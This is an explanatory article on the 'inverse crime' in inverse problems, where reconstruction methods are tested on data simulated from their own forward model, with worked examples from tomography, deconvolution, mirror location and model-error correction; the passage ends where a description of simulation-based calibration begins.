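# The inverse crime: validating reconstruction methods on data simulated from their own model

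## What the inverse crime is

The inverse crime is the practice of testing a reconstruction method on synthetic data made with the same model that the method assumes. The name comes from the mathematics of inverse problems, where researchers work out the inside of a body from X-rays, or the shape of a hidden object from the waves it scatters. Biologists do much the same when they simulate DNA under a model of evolution and then fit the same model to it. So do researchers who use artificial mixtures of known features to test sparse autoencoders, which are small networks meant to pick out the features that a larger neural network represents. Methods tend to do well in such tests, but how much of that success would carry over to other data depends on what the test data and the method had in common.

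### Forward models and inverse problems

An X-ray CT scanner sends narrow beams through a patient from many angles and measures how much of each beam gets through. Some tissues absorb more than others, as bone does compared with fat, and each reading depends on the total absorption along the beam's path. If we knew the absorption at every point in the body, we could compute the readings by adding up the absorption along each path. A rule like this, which computes the data a given cause would produce, is called a forward model. The radiologist needs to solve the inverse problem, which is to recover the cause, here the map of absorption, from the data.

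The inverse direction is harder, as a four-pixel picture shows. If the pixels form a square and the scanner measures only the two row sums and the two column sums, a picture with ones on one diagonal and zeros on the other gives a sum of 1 in every row and column. Its mirror image gives the same result, so no method can distinguish the two using only those four sums. More beams remove this ambiguity, but then noise becomes a problem, because many forward models nearly wipe out fine detail. If some pattern in the object reaches the data at a thousandth of its strength, undoing the forward model means multiplying that part of the data by a thousand, which turns a measurement error of 0.01 into an error of 10 in the picture.

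Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if its solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change greatly when the data change slightly. *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory* (Colton, 2003) surveys the field in which the term "inverse crime" took hold, and traces that field back to the radar and sonar of the Second World War. Operators could locate a target, and engineers then hoped to image it too, to tell a whale from a submarine. This imaging problem is ill-posed because the wave pattern far from an object varies extremely smoothly with direction, but noisy measurements do not, so in general no object would produce exactly the measured data. Even when a solution exists, a slight change in the data can change it greatly.

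Some extra information has to make up for this, and supplying it is called regularisation. Lionheart, in *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, gives a typical recipe from electrical impedance tomography, which estimates the conductivity inside a body from voltages on surface electrodes. Let V be the measured voltages and F(s) the voltages that the forward model predicts for a conductivity s. The method looks for the s that minimises

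‖V − F(s)‖² + α²‖L(s − s_ref)‖²

The first term measures the misfit to the data. The second penalises departures from a reference guess s_ref, where L is a matrix that responds to rapid variation and α sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, very different conductivities fit the voltages almost equally well. The penalty stabilises the answer, but by discouraging rapid variation it also rules out sharp transitions such as the edge of an organ. Other penalties allow jumps but rule out other features. Every regularised method therefore makes assumptions about the answer, and a test object may happen to satisfy them.

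### Why the tests use synthetic data

Nobody can check a CT image point by point against the living patient. Experimenters use synthetic data because it makes this kind of check possible. They choose an object, compute the readings it would give, pass only those readings to the reconstruction method, and compare the result with the original object.

Computing the readings requires a forward model, and most reconstruction methods already contain one (the F above), so the easiest approach is to use the same model for both simulation and reconstruction. Lionheart describes this as a natural and useful first test, because if a program cannot recover an object from noise-free data that its own forward model produced, and the object meets the program's assumptions, the program probably has a bug. The problem arises when researchers treat success in this test as evidence of how the method would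 perform on a patient.

### The warning of Colton and Kress

The standard source for the term is Colton and Kress's monograph *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory*, first published in 1992. After a series of numerical examples, they give "a warning sign against inverse crimes". To avoid "trivial inversion", the synthetic data must come from a forward solver with "no connection to the inverse solver". They add that not all published reconstructions meet this requirement.

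Their argument is short. Suppose the unknown is the surface of an object, and m numbers describe it, collected in a vector a. A numerical solver takes a and returns n values of the scattered wave. Solver and description together define a function g from m numbers to n numbers. Now choose a true surface a₀, compute the data g(a₀), and hand them to a reconstruction method that uses the same solver. The method has to solve

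g(a) = g(a₀)

This equation has the exact solution a = a₀ by construction. The original problem concerned a continuous surface and a physical wave, and was ill-posed. Only a finite set of equations remains, and if m and n are not too large, Colton and Kress find it "no surprise" that the method reconstructs the surface well.

It is less certain that they were the first to use the phrase. Wirgin, in *The inverse crime*, credits them with coining it and quotes the warning from the 1992 edition, but disputes that such inversions are always trivial. In the book's fourth edition, from 2019, they neither claim the phrase as their own nor cite anyone for it, so people may have used it in speech earlier.

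### A definition

Write the synthetic data as

y = S(x) + n

where x is the true object, n is noise, and S is the rule by which the generator, the procedure that makes the test data, turns an object into data. Let A be the forward model inside the reconstruction method. In the strict sense, the inverse crime is the case S = A. Wirgin defines it a little more widely, as the use of "the same (or very nearly the same)" theoretical ingredients on both sides, and most people who use the term would accept that extension, though nobody has fixed how near is too near.

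Rewriting the data shows what the crime removes:

y = A(x) + [S(x) − A(x)] + n

The term in brackets is the model error, the part of the noise-free data that the method's model cannot account for even when x is exactly right. *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, a chapter of a university course on computational imaging, uses this decomposition and notes that the model error is zero when S = A. It is never zero for a real scanner, because the scanner measures a continuous body while A works on a grid, and because the scanner's geometry and calibration are only approximately known. Kaipio and Somersalo (2007) observe in *Statistical inverse problems* that discretising a continuous problem introduces an error, and that even a small error can matter in an ill-posed problem because the inversion may magnify it just as it magnifies noise.

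### What else the data and the method can share

A simulation can share more than the operator with the method's model. Even when S and A are written as different operators, the test can still favour the method if the simulation uses the same grid, noise model or assumptions about x.

The grid can distort a test more than one might expect. *Generalized sampling* (2013) describes an instrument that measures the Fourier transform of a signal, that is, its content at different frequencies. The experimenter assumes that the signal consists of N pixels and replaces the integral that defines the Fourier transform with a sum over those pixels. The resulting "data" are a discrete Fourier transform, which a computer can invert exactly. They are also a rather poor approximation to what the instrument would have measured, so the test object is easy to recover partly because the simulation doesn't reproduce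 the real measurement.

A grid can also encode the structure of x. Colton and Kress give the example of a material whose properties jump at some depth. If the method represents the unknown as constant within each cell, and the cell boundaries fall on the true jumps, the reconstruction may show "spurious accuracy". The same can happen whenever the true object lies exactly in the family of functions that the method searches. In their own examples, Colton and Kress represent the unknown by cubic splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials, and choose test materials that splines cannot reproduce exactly, including one whose refractive index drops abruptly from 3.5 to 1.

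The simulation and the reconstruction can also share a noise model. Fitting by least squares amounts to assuming that the errors are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, and Lionheart remarks that mathematically trained people instinctively add exactly that kind of noise to the simulated data. Measurements on a living subject, however, have correlated errors, because the electrodes shift, their contact with the skin varies and the body moves. Reports are also often vague about the noise. "5% random noise" could mean 5% of each voltage or 5% of the largest one, which might completely obscure the small voltages. A lesser fault, which Lionheart calls an "inverse misdemeanour", is to run the test with only one sequence of pseudo-random numbers, since a lucky draw can be mistaken for typical performance.

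Finally, knowledge of the truth can enter through a reconstruction program's adjustable parameters, such as α above or the point at which an iteration stops. A researcher who tries values until the picture looks right, "knowing what the image was meant to be", has used the answer to tune the method without changing S or A. Lionheart says this also happens with experimental data and recommends blind trials as the remedy. This form of sharing is the hardest for readers to detect, since a paper will normally report the final settings but not the search that led to them.

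### Two neighbouring faults

The inverse crime differs from testing on training data, where a method can succeed by memorising examples it has already seen. In the inverse crime, the test examples may all be new, but their data are simulated with the same model that the method uses for reconstruction. Holding out a test set therefore prevents testing on training data but not the inverse crime.

It is harder to tell whether methods that learn from data commit the inverse crime, because they may contain no explicit A. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) uses one simulator of X-ray projections to make both its training pairs and its test data. It argues that this is not an inverse crime because the method uses only the pairs and never calls the simulator, and because in practice one device might well supply both sets of data. That is correct by the strict definition. But the course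 chapter *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* treats a shared simulator as a form of the crime, because a network can learn the simulator's simplifications and then fail on data without them. The chapter's view seems safer when the data are meant to stand in for a real instrument, since a method that has learned S from examples has an A close to S, even if nobody wrote it down. The objection no longer applies if the same real scanner supplies both the training data and the later measurements.

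An inverse crime is also different from a lack of realism. A simulation may be unrealistic in ways that don't help the method, for instance if it adds more noise than any real instrument would. And if A described a scanner perfectly, a test with S = A would be both realistic and an inverse crime. The same chapter even calls the crime a "general attitude" of testing under unrealistically favourable conditions, but so wide a definition makes the term less useful for identifying the particular ingredients of a test that someone could change.

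### How different is different enough?

The usual precaution is to generate the data on a different grid from the one used for the inversion. *Modified Tikhonov regularization for identifying several sources* (2020) generated its data on a 64 × 64 mesh and solved the inverse problem on a 32 × 32 one, and on that basis states that it avoided inverse crimes. It added no noise. Lionheart would also want the data mesh to be much finer and not a strict refinement of the coarse one, whereas here every coarse cell divides into four. Even Colton and Kress do not follow "no connection" strictly. In their examples of reconstructing a material, they used 513 quadrature points to generate the data and 150 to invert them, or 129 and 50 in another case, but they applied the same type of numerical rule to closely related equations in both steps. Some connection is unavoidable, because a method cannot recover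 anything from data unrelated to its model.

Not every difference between S and A noticeably affects the result. *AdjointFlow* (2026), which presents a learned method for scientific inverse problems, trained it for seismic imaging on data from a fourth-order solver and tested it on data from a less accurate second-order one. The effect on performance was negligible. This is reassuring about the solver's order but provides little evidence about differences in physics, because the physics stayed the same. The course chapter *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* includes a small demonstration whose method assumes that a 40-point signal reaches the detector unchanged. The reconstruction error is 0.0191 with data made on that assumption and 0.0189 with data altered by a slight blur, although the chapter presents the second experiment as the less favourable one. The signal is so smooth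 that the blur changes it less than the noise does, and the method just copies its input, so it doesn't amplify either change. In a strongly ill-posed problem, the same blur could matter a great deal.

To judge how far to trust a result, one has to know more than whether it involved an inverse crime. One has to know which ingredients the data and the method shared, change them, and check whether the conclusion still holds. The cases that follow differ widely in subject and in how much was shared, but the question in each is which conclusions survive when S and A differ.

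## A blurred signal reconstructed on the grid that produced it

The effect of the crime is easiest to see when the method's model is linear and can be written as an invertible matrix A. The method can then recover the object by multiplying the data by A⁻¹. Plain inversion is unsuitable for badly ill-posed problems, but it shows where the errors come from, and much of the result carries over to regularised methods.

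### Where the error comes from

For data y = S(x) + n, the estimate is

x̂ = A⁻¹S(x) + A⁻¹n

Since x = A⁻¹Ax, subtracting the truth gives

x̂ − x = A⁻¹[S(x) − Ax] + A⁻¹n

The bracket is the model error, which vanishes in an inverse crime, so only noise can make the estimate wrong. If the experimenter adds no noise, the estimate equals the truth for every object and every invertible A, apart from rounding error. A perfect reconstruction in such a test is therefore no evidence that the instrument determines the object well.

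How much error the inverse crime removes from the reconstruction depends on how A⁻¹ acts on the model error. Every square matrix has a singular value decomposition, which pairs perpendicular patterns in the object with perpendicular patterns in the data. A turns each object pattern into its data pattern multiplied by a number d, called a singular value, and inversion divides by d. When d is small, inversion therefore greatly magnifies any noise or model error that resembles the data pattern. The largest singular value divided by the smallest is the condition number, the greatest factor by which inversion can increase a relative error.

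Suppose two detectors record an object made of two pixels, and let A have the rows (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), so that each detector records almost the same mixture of the pixels. The pattern (1, 1) has singular value 1.99 and the pattern (1, −1) has 0.01, so the condition number is 199. If the true object is (1, 1), the exact data are (1.99, 1.99), and inverting A returns (1, 1).

Suppose that the first real detector reads half a per cent high and the second half a per cent low. The model error is about (0.01, −0.01), the data become (2.00, 1.98), and inversion returns (2, 0). A half per cent error in the data has produced a 100 per cent error in each pixel. If both detectors had read half a per cent high, the estimate would have been (1.005, 1.005), so the size of a model error is a poor guide to its effect on the estimate unless its direction is also known.

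The mistake doesn't show in the fit, because the object (2, 0) reproduces the data exactly under A. Repeating the measurement doesn't help either, because averaging a hundred readings cuts independent random noise tenfold but doesn't reduce the error from a miscalibrated detector, which is the same each time.

Regularisation reduces the error in this example. With the penalty α²‖x‖² and α = 0.1, the method reconstructs the data (2.00, 1.98) as roughly (1.01, 0.99), which is close to the truth. But an object (2, 0), measured without any model error, would produce the same data and therefore the same reconstruction. The penalty removes almost all of the difference between the pixels, so the result is accurate here only because the true pixels happened to be equal.

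For any linear method that multiplies the data by a matrix R, the error is

x̂ − x = (RA − I)x + R[S(x) − Ax] + Rn

where I is the identity matrix. The term (RA − I)x is the distortion that regularisation causes even with perfect data. A larger α generally increases this distortion and reduces the magnification of noise and model error. In a noise-free inverse crime only the distortion remains, so the best setting appears to be no regularisation at all, and a researcher who tunes α on such data will choose a value far too small for a real instrument. The crime may also favour one method over another, an effect that experiments on sparse-view CT have measured.

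### Removing a blur from 64 points

In the lecture notes *Computational Inverse Problems*, Siltanen (2010) demonstrates all this on deconvolution, the task of removing a known blur. The signal is defined on the interval from 0 to 1. It equals 1 between 1/4 and 1/2, 2 between 3/4 and 7/8, and 0 elsewhere. The blur replaces each value with the average over a window of width 0.1. Siltanen represents the signal and the data by 64 points each, builds the corresponding 64 × 64 matrix A, and reconstructs the signal by plain inversion. The relative error is the length of the difference between the reconstruction and the true signal, as a percentage of the length of the true signal.

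| Grid used to make the data | Error without added noise | Error with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 64 points, as in the reconstruction | 0% | 40% |
| 487 points, interpolated to 64 | 40% | 100% |

On the shared grid without noise, the reconstruction is perfect. Siltanen then adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, one per cent of the signal's maximum height, and the reconstruction has an error of 40 per cent. That error has length 2.8, while a typical noise vector has length 0.16, so the inversion has magnified the noise about 17 times.

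For the second row, Siltanen computes the blurred signal on 487 points, interpolates it to the original 64, and inverts with the same matrix as before. The error is now 40 per cent without any noise, even though Siltanen's plots show the 64-point model approximating the continuous blur quite well. On the 64-point grid, the window contains seven points, each standing for 1/63 of the interval, so the blur is about 0.111 wide. On the 487-point grid, the window contains 49 points and the blur is about 0.101 wide. The inversion therefore corrects for a blur a tenth wider than the one in the data, and the interpolation adds some error.

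The figure of 100 per cent probably overstates the effect of changing the grid. The magnified model error and the magnified noise add as vectors, so the total can't exceed the sum of their lengths. If the model error contributed 40 per cent, the noise must have contributed at least 60, although noise of the same strength contributed only 40 on the shared grid. The random draw was probably less favourable this time. With the original draw, the total would have been at most 80 per cent. Repeating the test with many noise draws, as Lionheart advises, would show whether the draw explains the difference.

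Even the perfect result depended on the number of grid points. When Siltanen repeated the same-grid test with 128 points, the software returned no numbers. The matrix has an inverse with 64 points but not with 128, because the window on the 128-point grid contains 13 points, and some patterns that repeat every 13 points average to exactly zero everywhere.

A related teaching text from Helsinki, *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, uses a smoother blur that extends 0.04 to either side, so only five points on a 64-point grid represent it. Inversion again looks perfect on noise-free data from the same matrix, and one per cent noise makes the result useless. To avoid the crime, the text changes the blur as well as the grid. It widens the reach from 0.04 to 0.041, because nobody knows the blur of a real camera or recording exactly. It then computes the blurred signal at 1,000 points by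 a separate numerical integration and interpolates the result to the 64 points with splines. The text calls using both the same blur and the same grid "an inverse felony". After the changes the noise-free reconstruction is no longer perfect, but the experiment can't show which of the three changes mattered most because they were made together. Siltanen's version is more informative about the cause, because the formula for the blur stays the same.

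### Error bars without errors

Some researchers simulate data and attach error bars but don't add the errors themselves, either because they forget or because they think accurate data can only help. UC San Diego's *Adding Noise to Synthetic Data* shows what goes wrong with Occam's inversion, a geophysics method that looks for the simplest model that fits the data to within their stated errors. The true model is a straight line with slope 1.0, the error bars are 0.75, and the method penalises slope. It has to stop at a root-mean-square misfit of 1.0, where the typical deviation from the data equals one error bar.

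When the data contain noise, the random scatter accounts for much of the permitted misfit, and the method recovers a slope of 0.89. Without noise, the true line would fit perfectly, but the method still flattens the line until it reaches the full permitted misfit, so the recovered slope drops to 0.74. The deviations then follow a trend along the line instead of scattering at random, which contradicts the noise model used to set the misfit target.

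This fault resembles the inverse crime in that the simulated data lack an error that real data would contain, but here the omission makes the method look worse. A geophysicist planning a survey would underestimate what the survey could resolve. With ordinary least squares, the omission usually makes little difference, although the method may then fit the data exactly, which rarely happens with field data. The direction of the bias depends on how the method handles the errors it is designed to allow for.

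### Why the usual precautions help

Lionheart's advice to avoid a strict refinement of the reconstruction mesh can look fussy, but for X-ray tomography there is a simple reason for it. Each entry of the matrix is the length of one beam inside one pixel. If every coarse pixel is a block of fine pixels, the lengths in the fine pixels add up to the length in the coarse one. Calvetti and Somersalo (2026), in *Spotlight, priorsketching and Bayesian approximation error paradigms*, write this as

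A_coarse = A_fine Pᵀ

where Pᵀ copies the value of each coarse pixel into all the fine pixels within it. It follows that an object with a constant value on each coarse pixel gives exactly the same data on both grids. An experimenter who tests with such an object commits the inverse crime in the strict sense, however fine the data grid. Siltanen chose 487 points because 487 is not a multiple of 64.

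In electrical impedance tomography, refining the mesh changes the simulated voltages because a finer mesh approximates the electric field more accurately, especially near the edges of the electrodes. But the cell boundaries of the coarse mesh may still coincide with the edges of the test object. Lionheart's rule is that the reconstruction program should not have information about the mesh that produced the data, unless it openly uses prior information about where the edges lie.

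Simulating the data on a finer mesh cannot reveal errors in the physical model. Many groups in impedance tomography used to collect data from three-dimensional bodies and reconstruct the bodies as if they were flat. Current spreads out of the plane of the electrodes, so no two-dimensional conductivity map fits the measurements accurately, and attempts to fit one put anomalies in the wrong place and distort their shape. A researcher who simulated the data in two dimensions would not see these errors on any mesh. This is one reason Lionheart regards an independent forward model as best practice and a different mesh as the minimum. An independent solver can also expose programming mistakes, because a bug in a shared forward routine affects both the data and the reconstruction and may cancel out.

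The two-pixel example shows why realistic noise matters. If both readings err in the same direction, the estimate hardly changes, but equal errors in opposite directions ruin it. Noise with the right overall size but the wrong correlations between readings may therefore make the test far too easy or too hard. Rounding error in the electronics also needs some thought. In a common type of impedance scanner, an amplifier scales each voltage by a factor that depends on which electrodes are in use, and the device then digitises the result. Lionheart would therefore add equal noise to the scaled voltages, not the original ones.

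The most convincing check short of testing on a patient uses a phantom, for example a tank of salt water with objects of known shape inside. The data come from physical measurements, so the method can't share a simulator with them. Phantoms are still easier than patients because experimenters can first measure the tank without the objects and use that measurement to calibrate the forward model, including the electrical contact at each electrode. They have no such reference for a living chest, where errors in electrode position, contact and body shape may outweigh the effect of the conductivity they want to image. Lionheart complains of conference papers in which methods do very well on a single circular object but aren't shown on complex ones, and asks authors to present their failures. He admits that his own work contains examples of these faults.

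### Treating model error as a kind of noise

Avoiding the crime reveals the model error but does nothing to reduce it. Kaipio and Somersalo developed a method that estimates the model error statistically and allows for it in the reconstruction. It needs an accurate forward model, A_fine, which may be too slow for routine use, and a faster coarse one, A. It also needs a prior, a probability distribution that expresses which objects one expects before seeing the data. The data then satisfy

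y = A(x) + m + n, with m = A_fine(x) − A(x)

For a known object, anyone could compute m and subtract it. The object is unknown, but the prior makes it possible to find out what m is usually like. Somersalo, in *Inverse Crimes, Model Discrepacy and Statistical Error Modeling*, gives the procedure. Draw many objects from the prior, run both models on each, and record the differences. Compute the mean μ of these differences and their covariance Σ, which describes how far they vary and which readings err together. If the measurement noise has mean zero and covariance C, treat the total error as Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C + Σ. The reconstruction then minimises

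(y − μ − A(x))ᵀ(C + Σ)⁻¹(y − μ − A(x)) + a penalty from the prior

The slow model runs only once per sampled object, and all those runs can happen before any measurement. The method is still in use. For example, *Taylor Approximation Variance Reduction for Approximation Errors in PDE-constrained Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2025) also computes the error statistics in advance from prior samples.

Somersalo points out that the model error has a nonzero mean and strong correlations between channels, so simply assuming a larger noise variance for every reading would misrepresent it. If the model error in the two-pixel example is equally likely to be (0.01, −0.01) or (−0.01, 0.01), its mean is zero, and its covariance reflects that the readings err by equal amounts in opposite directions. With no other noise, and a Gaussian prior that gives both pixels the same mean and independent standard deviations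 of 1, the method estimates (1.33, 0.67) from the data (2.00, 1.98), with a standard deviation of about 0.58 for each pixel. The estimate is still wrong by a third, but the truth lies within the stated uncertainty, and the sum of the pixels remains exactly right. A larger variance for every reading would have needlessly made the sum uncertain too.

### What happened in computed and measured examples

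Calvetti, Dunlop and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Updating of Model Error for Bayesian Inversion*, tested the method on simulated impedance tomography with 16 electrodes. They simulated the voltages on a mesh of 2,418 vertices and reconstructed the conductivity on one of 877. The noise was a thousandth of the largest voltage, small enough for model error to dominate. When they ignored the model error, artefacts around the electrodes completely hid the objects inside the body. The coarse mesh could not reproduce the steep voltage changes at the electrode edges, and the reconstruction compensated by raising the conductivity there. The artefacts disappeared when they accounted for the model error using its mean and covariance, estimated from 1,500 prior draws.

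This test avoids the usual inverse crime, since the data come from a different mesh. But the fine model that produced the data also supplied the error statistics, so the method still includes the model that generated its test data. A second example, by Calvetti and Somersalo, has the same weakness. In it the outline of the body is uncertain, and a sample of only five random outlines and conductivities was enough to remove the artefacts. However, the true outline came from the same random family as those five. Calvetti and Somersalo openly state their assumption that the prior must be able to represent the true shape.

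Calvetti and Somersalo also ran a harder test on measured data, using 51,480 X-ray readings of a lotus root. Their fine model had 128 × 128 pixels. The coarse one kept the fine pixels in the central quarter of the image and merged the rest into 12 large blocks, which reduced the number of unknowns from 16,384 to 4,108. Nobody had an exact map of the root, so the reference was a reconstruction from the same readings with the fine model. Ignoring the coarse model's error blurred the central region and put a halo around it, with deviations from the reference of up to about a third of the image's full range. Including error statistics from 250 prior draws reduced the deviations by roughly a factor of ten. The corrected coarse model can therefore nearly match the fine one on real data, but the experiment can't show how close either comes to the root itself.

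Nissinen (2011), in *Modelling errors in electrical impedance tomography*, tested the method on laboratory measurements, including some from a chest phantom. Nissinen found that it compensated efficiently for errors caused by coarse meshes, unknown electrode contact, a truncated model of the vessel and an unknown body shape. These tests are better evidence than the simulations because neither model produced the data.

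The correction doesn't always help. Calvetti, Dunlop and colleagues also estimated how easily fluid flows through a porous material, using pressure readings at 25 points and a linear approximation to the flow equations. Kaipio and Somersalo's method did about as well as ignoring the model error. Both approaches found the shape of the permeable regions but not how permeable they were. One likely reason is that the model error depends on the object, so its average over the prior may be a poor guide to its value for the actual object. Calvetti and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, each time drawing the sample objects from the latest estimate instead of the prior, and this recovered the permeability too. In a one-dimensional test where they could compute the ideal answer, the repeated correction brought the estimate about a third closer to it, but made the stated uncertainty less accurate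 than if they had ignored the model error.

### Errors that both models share

The method can correct only for differences between the coarse model and the accurate one. Somersalo says that it replaces "reality" with a "pretty good" model. It can still correct for simplified physics if someone can compute the more accurate physics. Nissinen mentions work in optical tomography that used a simplified diffusion model of light and estimated that model's error from the more exact theory of radiative transfer.

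An effect missing from both models contributes nothing to m. For example, the standard X-ray model in Siltanen's notes neglects scattering and the way absorption depends on the energy of the rays. Refining the pixels adds neither effect, so the sampled differences between a fine and a coarse version don't include them. The same would happen with the two pixels if the accurate model also assumed perfectly calibrated detectors. Every sampled difference would be zero, so Σ would be zero and the method would return (2, 0) with no uncertainty.

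## Wirgin's defence: locating a mirror with the model that made the data

In a short 2004 paper, Wirgin replies to Colton and Kress's warning by arguing that inverting data with the model that made them is not always trivial and can reveal something useful about the problem. He also concludes, more doubtfully, that anyone who wants accurate reconstructions should ignore their advice to keep the model that makes the data unconnected to the one that inverts them.

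### One unknown and one measurement

Wirgin reduces the inverse problem to one unknown number φ between 0 and 1 and one measurement. The generator turns φ into the datum Φ(φ). The method has its own model E and looks for a value ε that reproduces the datum, which means solving what Wirgin calls the comparison equation:

E(ε) − Φ(φ) = 0

The reconstruction is perfect if ε = φ. Wirgin builds both functions from the same series, with the same coefficients. The test is an inverse crime if the series stops at the same term in both functions; otherwise, the method's model differs from the model that generated the data.

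Suppose that both are quadratic, a₀ + a₁z + a₂z². The constants cancel, and the comparison equation factorises:

(ε − φ)[a₁ + a₂(ε + φ)] = 0

The two solutions are the true value, ε = φ, and ε = −φ − a₁/a₂. With a₀ = 0, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, for example, a true value of 0.3 gives the datum 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, but so does 0.7. Even with the exact model and noise-free data, the method cannot determine which is correct. If a₁ and a₂ are both positive, the second solution is negative and can be ruled out if the answer is known to lie between 0 and 1.

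Wirgin also considers a model that consists only of a constant, and says that the correct solution need not exist in that case. That is not quite right, because in an inverse crime the equation becomes 0 = 0, which every ε satisfies. An inverse crime guarantees that the correct value is among the solutions, but here the datum contains no information about which solution is correct.

### The mirror

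Wirgin's physical example is a flat mirror at an unknown height φ. A plane wave strikes it head-on, and the experimenter measures the reflectivity, a complex number that compares the reflected wave with the incoming one:

a₀ exp(−2ikφ)

Here k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and a₀ = −1 if the mirror conducts perfectly. The reflected wave is equally strong at every height, so only its phase, the point it has reached in its cycle, depends on φ. Raising the mirror by half a wavelength changes the round trip by a whole wavelength, which brings the phase back to where it was. The comparison equation therefore has the solutions

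ε = φ + nπ/k

for every whole number n. If the true height is 0.3, a single measurement leaves these candidates between 0 and 1:

| k | Spacing π/k | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.314 | 0.300, 0.614, 0.928 |
| 7 | 0.449 | 0.300, 0.749 |
| 20 | 0.157 | 0.143, 0.300, 0.457, 0.614, 0.771, 0.928 |

Measurements at k = 10 and k = 7 together leave 0.300 as the only candidate. Wirgin points out that the true height is the only candidate that stays the same at every frequency, and concludes that two or more frequencies are enough to locate the mirror. But two are enough only if the experimenter chooses them well. A measurement at k = 20 rules out none of the candidates left by k = 10, because its candidates are half as far apart and include all the old ones. Even k = 10 and k = 7 share a second candidate, π away from 0.300, so they would not be enough if the mirror could be anywhere between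 0 and 4.

Noise further restricts the choice of k. At k = 7, a mirror at 0.614 would produce a phase 108 degrees away from the measured one, which is easy to detect. At k = 10.5, the difference would be only 18 degrees, so a modest phase error could make the wrong height look acceptable.

An experimenter can work all this out before building anything, by using the same model to simulate the data and to locate the mirror. Wirgin recommends using the inverse crime this way to choose experiments that eliminate false solutions. The ambiguity comes from the wave, not the computer program, so it would also affect a real mirror.

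A same-model test doesn't always reveal such an ambiguity. Many methods start from a guess and adjust it to reduce the misfit until they reach a minimum. With k = 10, a search that starts at 0.40 ends at the true height, while one that starts at 0.55 ends at 0.614. A researcher who starts only from 0.40 will report a perfect reconstruction.

### A linear method for quadratic data

Wirgin then gives the method a simpler model than the generator. The data are quadratic, a₀ + a₁φ + a₂φ², but the method assumes a₀ + a₁ε. The comparison equation now has the single solution

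ε = φ + (a₂/a₁)φ²

The method's relative error is |(a₂/a₁)φ|. If a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5 and φ = 0.3, the method returns 0.345, which is 15 per cent too high. Wirgin infers that someone who wants to recover a parameter very accurately should not choose an estimator (the method's model) unconnected to the predictor (the model that generated the data).

This is good advice for building a method, since its model should be close to whatever produces the data, but Colton and Kress were advising on how to test one. Suppose a real instrument has the quadratic response and the method is linear. The method will return 0.345 from the real measurement, whatever data the researcher used to test it. When tested on linear data, it returns exactly 0.3, so the inverse crime reduces the reported error from 15 per cent to zero without changing the error in practice. To reduce the error in practice, the researcher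 would have to add the quadratic term to the method.

The seismologist Daniel Trad makes the same point about methods that map rock layers from reflected sound waves. These methods repeatedly compare predicted with recorded data and use the difference, the residual, to correct the map. Trad's *Mismatches between physics and operators for least squares Kirchhoff and RTM* splits the residual into a part caused by errors in the map and a part caused by model error. Without the second part, the inversion is easier than with real data. Wirgin's linear method has the additional problem that its wrong answer fits the datum exactly, so there is no residual to show the error.

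Wirgin is right that a large mismatch doesn't in itself make a test better. If the generator resembles neither the method's model nor the real instrument, the errors can't be used to predict how accurate the method will be in practice. Simulating a difference that might really exist between the model and the instrument is more useful. If the researcher suspects a curvature of up to a₂ = 0.5, the formula shows that the relative error could approach 50 per cent for φ near 1.

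### Why failure shows more than success

Normally, a method is reliable on real data only if it can recover objects from data that its own model produces, and if that model is close enough to reality. A same-model test checks only the first condition.

If the method fails, model error can't be the reason. The program may have a bug, several objects may fit the data, or the measurements may contain too little information. The search may also have stopped too early, or the test object may violate the method's assumptions. Most of these problems would remain with real data.

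If the method succeeds, it can invert its own model, at least for the objects and noise levels tested. Success provides no evidence that the model is right, because the test uses no real data and the result would have been the same however badly the model described reality.

Success on simulated data can still help to locate a problem. *Toward Realistic Modelling, Imaging and Inversion Testing*, by Trad and Sanchez, describes a laboratory experiment that imitated a medical scan, with two dense objects on a plate and a sound source and receiver on rotating arms. When Trad and Sanchez simulated the experiment with the same arrangement of sources and receivers, their method found the objects within one or two iterations, so the arrangement was adequate in principle. They then compared the simulated signals with the recorded ones and found that an earlier processing step had deleted much of the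 signal from the objects. Restoring it was not enough, because the recorded pulse reverberated too much. The method detected the objects after Trad and Sanchez subtracted a recording of the empty plate.

Trad and Sanchez use matched data in this way as an upper limit on quality. The limit is not strict, because unrealistically clean data can occasionally make a method look worse, as in the survey example with error bars but no errors.

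### Verification and validation

Engineers who simulate aircraft or reactors have separate names for checking the two conditions. Verification checks whether a program solves its model correctly, and validation checks whether the model represents reality well enough for its intended use. Roache (1998), following Boehm and Blottner, calls them "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations". Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) write in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* that the relationship between simulation and the real world is not an issue in verification, whereas validation requires a comparison with experimental data.

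Verification often relies on problems with known answers. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) describes the method of manufactured solutions, in which the tester chooses the answer and works out which problem it solves. For example, suppose a program solves −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends. The tester chooses u = sin(πx), differentiates it twice to get f = π² sin(πx), gives this f to the program and compares the output with sin(πx). If theory predicts that halving the grid spacing divides the error by four, the tester can check that too.

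Nobody objects to this artificial answer, because the test supports only a claim about the program. The test is also more demanding than a strict inverse crime. The sine curve solves the continuous equation exactly, so the comparison reveals the error due to the grid. When the data and the reconstruction share a grid, that error cancels, as it did in Siltanen's first test.

Generating the data on a finer grid corrects this weakness, but it is still verification, since both grids approximate the same equations. Changing the physics in the generator shows how sensitive the method is to a particular error, but only measurements can show whether that error occurs. In *Toolkits and Techniques for Debugging Inverse Problems*, Boyle, Lionheart and Adler recommend working in a similar order for impedance imaging. They first check the components separately, for instance the forward model against analytic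 solutions, then pass synthetic data through the whole program, from simple cases to realistic ones, and finally compare real data with simulated data.

### Simulation-based calibration

Statisticians have developed a same-model test that they use deliberately for verification. A Bayesian method starts with a prior for the unknown parameters and combines it with the data to obtain the posterior, the distribution that describes what is known afterwards. Most models have no simple formula for the posterior, so an algorithm produces random draws from it, and these draws may be wrong. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, refined an earlier check by Cook, Gelman and Rubin into the following procedure:

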